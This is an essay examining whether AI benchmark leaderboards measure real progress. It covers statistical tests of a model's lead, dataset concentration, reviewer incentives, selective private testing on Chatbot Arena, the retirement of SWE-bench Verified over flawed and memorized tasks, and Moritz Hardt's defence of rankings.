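"State of the art" usually means the model with the highest average score. Readers may also assume that this model leads by a meaningful margin, wins on most tasks and would stay ahead if a few tasks were removed. Oh (2026) turns these assumptions into tests in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. A lead fails if its average size is no more than 0.2 times its standard deviation across tasks, if the leader wins on 60 per cent of tasks or fewer, or if removing 20 per cent of tasks or fewer can reverse the order.

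In the invented example above, B's leads over A are −10, 15 and −2 points. The average lead is 1 point and the standard deviation is about 12.8, a ratio of 0.08, so the lead fails the test of size. It also fails the test of consistency, because B wins only one of the three tasks. It passes the test of stability even though removing Task 2 reverses the order. One task out of three is more than 20 per cent, so this test can't detect the problem with so few tasks.

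Oh compared every pair of top models, usually the top 20, on each of ten public leaderboards. The share of pairs that failed at least one test ranged from 39 per cent on MMLU, a benchmark of knowledge in 57 subjects, to 75 per cent on a leaderboard for forecasting time series. Oh reports that more than half of all comparisons failed, but this figure depends partly on what counts as a separate leaderboard. Three of the ten come from one benchmark for tabular data and two from one benchmark for time series, and all five have failure rates above half. On four others, which cover language models, speech recognition and models that handle images and text, most leads passed all three tests.

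A model whose lead fails the test still has the higher average, and someone who cares only about average performance may reasonably choose it. Oh objects to the wording, and says authors who have shown only a higher average should write that their model "ranks first on this benchmark" and report how many tasks it wins. This advice matters most for the highest-ranked models. On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, and the first-placed model led the second by less than a tenth of one per cent.

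Adding more tasks of the same kind may not help. Oh found that failure rates on MMLU were similar whether the test used as few as seven subjects or all 57. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) explains why the same can happen with agents. An agent combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. Some models work better with one scaffold than with another, so a model may rank highly because it happened to be tested with a scaffold that suits it.

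Hardy and colleagues measured the reliability of rankings on a scale from 0, where differences in score are all noise, to 1, where they all reflect lasting differences between the things ranked. On the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for agents, which are particular combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models themselves. A company that plans to use an agent exactly as it appears on the leaderboard can therefore trust the ranking much more than one that plans to put the same model into its own software.

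With an unlimited number of similar tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models would be

reliability = V / (V + S/n)

where V is the variance due to lasting differences between models, S is the variance due to how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. If V and S are equal and there are two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1/1.5, or about 0.67, however many tasks the makers add. On the real benchmarks, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

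Combining different benchmarks helps much more. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of using one, would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. This is a good reason to use aggregate scores to judge which model does best across many kinds of work, though a reliable benchmark ranking may still be a poor guide to real work. A plain average may not be the best way to combine the scores. Hardy and colleagues' ranking, which adjusted for differences in scaffolds and benchmarks, agreed better with four outside benchmarks than a plain average did (a mean Kendall correlation of 0.79 against 0.46), but three of those four comparisons involved only six or seven models.

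## How leaderboards steer research, and the case for them

The third premise is that researchers and reviewers decide by rank and treat everything else as unimportant. The conclusion is that this makes research drift away from its purpose. The most systematic evidence of how researchers behave comes from a record of which datasets they use.

### Which datasets researchers use

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied Papers With Code, an online catalogue that linked machine-learning papers to their datasets. For each of 133 tasks, such as face recognition, they measured how evenly researchers spread their work over the available datasets between 2015 and 2020.

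Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. It equals the average difference in use between every pair of datasets, divided by twice the average use. For example, if researchers used a task's four datasets 60, 25, 10 and 5 times, the six differences are 35, 50, 55, 15, 20 and 5, and their average is 30. The average use is 25, so the coefficient is 30/50, or 0.60.

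By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of the tasks, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the period. A rise of that size is roughly the change in the example from 53, 25, 14 and 8 uses to 60, 25, 10 and 5, which is noticeable but modest. In language processing, the source of much of the criticism of leaderboards, the rise was significantly smaller, and under some versions of the statistical model there may have been none.

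Researchers also borrow datasets from other tasks. In half of the tasks, they did so at least 57.8 per cent of the time. The median was 71.9 per cent in computer vision but 27.4 per cent in language processing. In image generation, just 7.49 per cent of papers tested models on data made for that task. Borrowing is often sensible, and Koch and colleagues credit it with important advances in method. But a dataset made for recognising objects may be a poor test of how well a model generates pictures of them. A shortage of alternatives doesn't alone explain the borrowing, since most communities had created more datasets than they had imported but used the new ones less.

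A third analysis covered 43,140 uses of datasets, counting a paper once for each dataset it used. More than half of these uses involved datasets from only twelve institutions, most of them elite and Western. In face recognition, four of the eight leading datasets were funded solely by corporations, the US military or the Chinese government.

None of this shows why researchers chose the datasets they did. A community that understands the limits of its favourite benchmark could have the same Gini coefficient as one that has forgotten them. Koch and colleagues point out that a community has to concentrate on a benchmark for a while to learn whether it is any good, and that few institutions can collect medical records or logs from self-driving cars. A researcher may also choose a popular dataset because results for rival methods are already available.

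### Why a high score helps a paper

Critics usually attribute the concentration to how papers get accepted. A reviewer with little time may not know a paper's topic well. Judging whether its idea is original takes expertise, but anyone can see whether its score is the highest in a table. The reviewer therefore gives the score a lot of weight, and a paper with a record score gets in more easily. Authors need publications, so they choose projects that are likely to raise the score. This can happen even if no reviewer or author believes that the score is all that matters, and even if they all dislike the result.

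Koch and colleagues note that the government funders who first promoted benchmarks wanted to know what their grants were buying. Programme managers chose tests to suit long-term plans. A student can now pick a benchmark from a website with the next conference deadline in mind. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe beating the state of the art as the field's "iron rule" for justifying a new method. In 2019 a researcher complained publicly about a three-line review from EMNLP, a large language-processing conference, in which the reviewer's main criticism was that the paper's results did not beat the best existing models.

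Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 critical studies from 2014 to 2024 and found the same complaint in many of them. In one of them, Church and Hestness warned in 2019 that the field was "turning into a giant leaderboard". Popular benchmarks are also hard to displace. Of the 3,765 benchmarks that Ott and colleagues examined, few came into wide use. Koch and Peterson argue that this favours methods that reliably improve with more data and computing power, because the safest way to get a record score is to extend a method that already works.

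The review is better evidence that the complaint is common than that it is correct, because Eriksson and colleagues began with well-cited critiques and followed the citations, which was bound to lead them to critics. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, say that reviewers under time pressure often give too much weight to benchmark results, but the two works they cite for this are about biomedical research and research funding. They also describe an exception. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones, explicitly did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. None of these works counts how many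 papers reviewers rejected for lacking a record score. The incentive is very plausible, and many people who work under it describe it, but its size is unknown.

More direct evidence for the conclusion comes from medicine. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study by Blagec and colleagues, who compared what clinicians said they wanted from AI with the existing clinical benchmarks. Most benchmarks did not meet the clinicians' needs, and the tasks they wanted most urgently had no benchmark. Researchers can still work on a problem that has no benchmark, but if the critics are right about reviewers, they will find the work harder to publish.

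### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Companies have even more reason to pursue a high rank, because it can bring them customers and investors. Chatbot Arena became the best-known ranking of chatbots after it opened in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength. The site appealed to people partly because it covered the open-ended requests they make of chatbots, which older benchmarks left out.

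*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site, and they began the study because they suspected the site was showing those models too rarely.

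Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model twice under different names. The entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is noise. That is true, but a company that picks its best score is exploiting that noise. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95 per cent intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical entries would on average score about two standard deviations, or a little over 20 points, too high. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so the company could also choose one that voters really preferred.

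Arena also replied that any company may test as many versions as it likes, as long as the site has room. Singh and colleagues believe that only some companies knew this, and they found no private tests by academic laboratories during the months they monitored. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the version of Llama 4 that did so well with the leaderboard's voters was not the one Meta released to the public.

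Companies whose models appear more often on Arena also collect more of its users' requests, which they can use for training. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the model improved little on other tasks.

This is a good example of Goodhart's law but weak evidence of the McNamara fallacy. A company that spends heavily to reach first place may still care about cost and safety and test for both in private. A customer who buys the top model without asking about either does commit the fallacy, but Singh and colleagues did not study customers. There was also some self-correction. Outsiders exposed the practice, and in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked them and promised improvements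 while disputing several of their claims.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Developers sometimes abandon a benchmark themselves. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark it had published in 2024. The benchmark has 500 tasks taken from the history of open-source software. In each task, a model reads the description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI had made this version because the original SWE-bench had too many faulty tasks.

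After the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, OpenAI looked for flaws in the tasks. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 82 of them, which is 59.4 per cent of the tasks examined and 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark. In one, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so a working solution with any other name failed. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6 per cent, so the leading models had little left to gain by programming better.

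Models could still score higher by reproducing memorized answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce details of some descriptions or solutions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one solution when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI therefore concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

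OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of its tasks are broken too. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent are broken, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those have tests so lax that an incomplete solution passes, so a flawed benchmark can make a model look better than it is, as well as worse.

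The leaked answers had the effect that Goodhart's law describes, whether or not any developer meant to use them. Otherwise, the field mostly corrected itself, since a company with a strong commercial interest in high scores found the flaws and published them, including evidence against its own model. But the correction was slow, and the first replacement was also faulty. The correction also addressed only whether the tests measure correctness properly, and even perfect tests would not measure whether other programmers can understand and maintain the new code. OpenAI points to GDPval as a more expensive alternative, in which trained reviewers judge professional work as a whole.

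### Why a ranking can be right when the scores are wrong

Shared benchmarks have large advantages. Koch and colleagues explain that rich institutions pay for the data and everyone else can use it. Researchers can agree on whether a method works without waiting for peer review or settling their theoretical differences. This helped turn machine learning into what sociologists call a rapid discovery science.

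A benchmark can also vindicate people whom experts doubt. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that in 1987 the most advanced AI could not outperform supposedly "dumb" statistical methods on DARPA's first speech benchmark. In 2012 a neural network beat every other method on ImageNet by a wide margin, and the field changed direction without the network's designers having to win an argument about how vision works.

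The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts nearly everything the critics say but still defends benchmarks. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems about his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he lists complaints about gaming, bias and narrow goals and writes, "All of this is true." He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". They had little scientific basis, and researchers broke the rules of statistics by reusing public test sets for years, yet the field made enormous progress with them.

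His explanation is that rankings carry over much better than scores, as Recht, Kornblith and their colleagues found with ImageNet. The ranking is also largely the same on CIFAR-10, a much simpler dataset of tiny images. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. A researcher needs only the ranking to choose which design to develop further.

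Wrong labels show how this can happen. Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions and 10 per cent of the official answers are wrong at random. A model that is really right a fraction *a* of the time gets credit for 90 per cent of its right answers and 10 per cent of its wrong ones:

score = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

When some of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time might score 86 and one that is right 90 per cent of the time might score 82, so the better model still ranks higher. The ranking is reliable only if the wrong labels are unrelated to the models' mistakes. A model that had learned the labellers' prejudices could outscore a better one. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a page on the research of Hardt's group, reports that with unreliable labellers it is best to collect just one label per item.

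Hardt does not think the argument carries over easily to language models. ImageNet's competitors all trained on the same images, but language models train on different and largely unknown parts of the internet, so a worse model may score higher because its training data prepared it better for the test. He suggests training every model on the same practice material before testing it. Combining results from many tasks causes another problem, because the order of the best models can then depend on which weak models are in the table. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place. Model A beats Model B on two tasks and loses to it on a third, so A leads with an average place of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weak models then join, taking the last two places on the first two tasks but finishing between B and A on the third. A's places are now 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, so B takes the lead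 with its unchanged average of 1.67.

Hardt's defence therefore works best for image recognition in the 2010s and less well for the leaderboards that now get the most attention. It also doesn't address the first premise, since a ranking by accuracy can be perfectly reliable and still omit cost. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, suggests that critics and defenders are often talking about different uses of a score. A benchmark can guide research like a compass without certifying that a model is ready for a particular job. This distinction clears up many disputes about products, but the McNamara criticism also applies to benchmarks as guides for research, because researchers guided only by accuracy may neglect everything else.

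### What progress proves

Defenders also reply that researchers can chase scores and still serve the purpose of their work if abilities that nobody measures improve along with the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka observe that benchmark-driven research earned its first Nobel Prize in 2024. The prize recognised AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes and is useful to biologists who have no interest in leaderboards. Its design drew on attention, a technique that other researchers had developed for machine translation, so the translation work had benefits for protein research that no translation benchmark measured.

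This is a strong objection to the idea that leaderboards have led the whole field astray. Lotfi and colleagues do not dispute the achievements, but they argue that benchmarks selected good ideas rather than producing them. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, support vector machines outperformed neural networks on the benchmarks of the time, and most of the field switched to them. Neural networks survived because a few researchers kept working on them until faster chips and more data made them competitive. Lotfi and colleagues read the history of attention in the same way, arguing that biologists eventually benefited because language researchers had kept their own problems and standards for decades.

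Both sides can cite these examples. Benchmarks helped cause the neglect of neural networks, but results on a benchmark also revived interest in them in 2012. Every neglected idea that Lotfi and colleagues name eventually succeeded, so it is hard to tell how many others did not. They admit that nobody can observe research that never happened, and compare their case to protecting species before anyone knows which will matter. Their argument is a reason to fund some work that does not compete on scores, but it does not show how much the field has lost.

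Progress in ability is also weak evidence of other kinds of progress. A model can get much better at predicting protein structures or writing code without becoming cheaper to run or fairer, and without anyone understanding better how it works. Efficient models did appear, but users wanted them whether or not efficiency counted on leaderboards. No comparable group of customers pays for a better understanding of how models work.

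Lotfi and colleagues think the problem is most serious for goals such as safety and interpretability (the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its answers). There is a right answer to whether a photograph contains a bird, and decades of experience suggest that better scores on such questions accompany real progress. People still disagree about what would make a system safe or interpretable, so researchers can't yet know whether a higher score on a safety benchmark means a safer model. Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks but have conferences judge papers under several separate sets of criteria, so that a paper with a new idea and an ordinary score could still be accepted.
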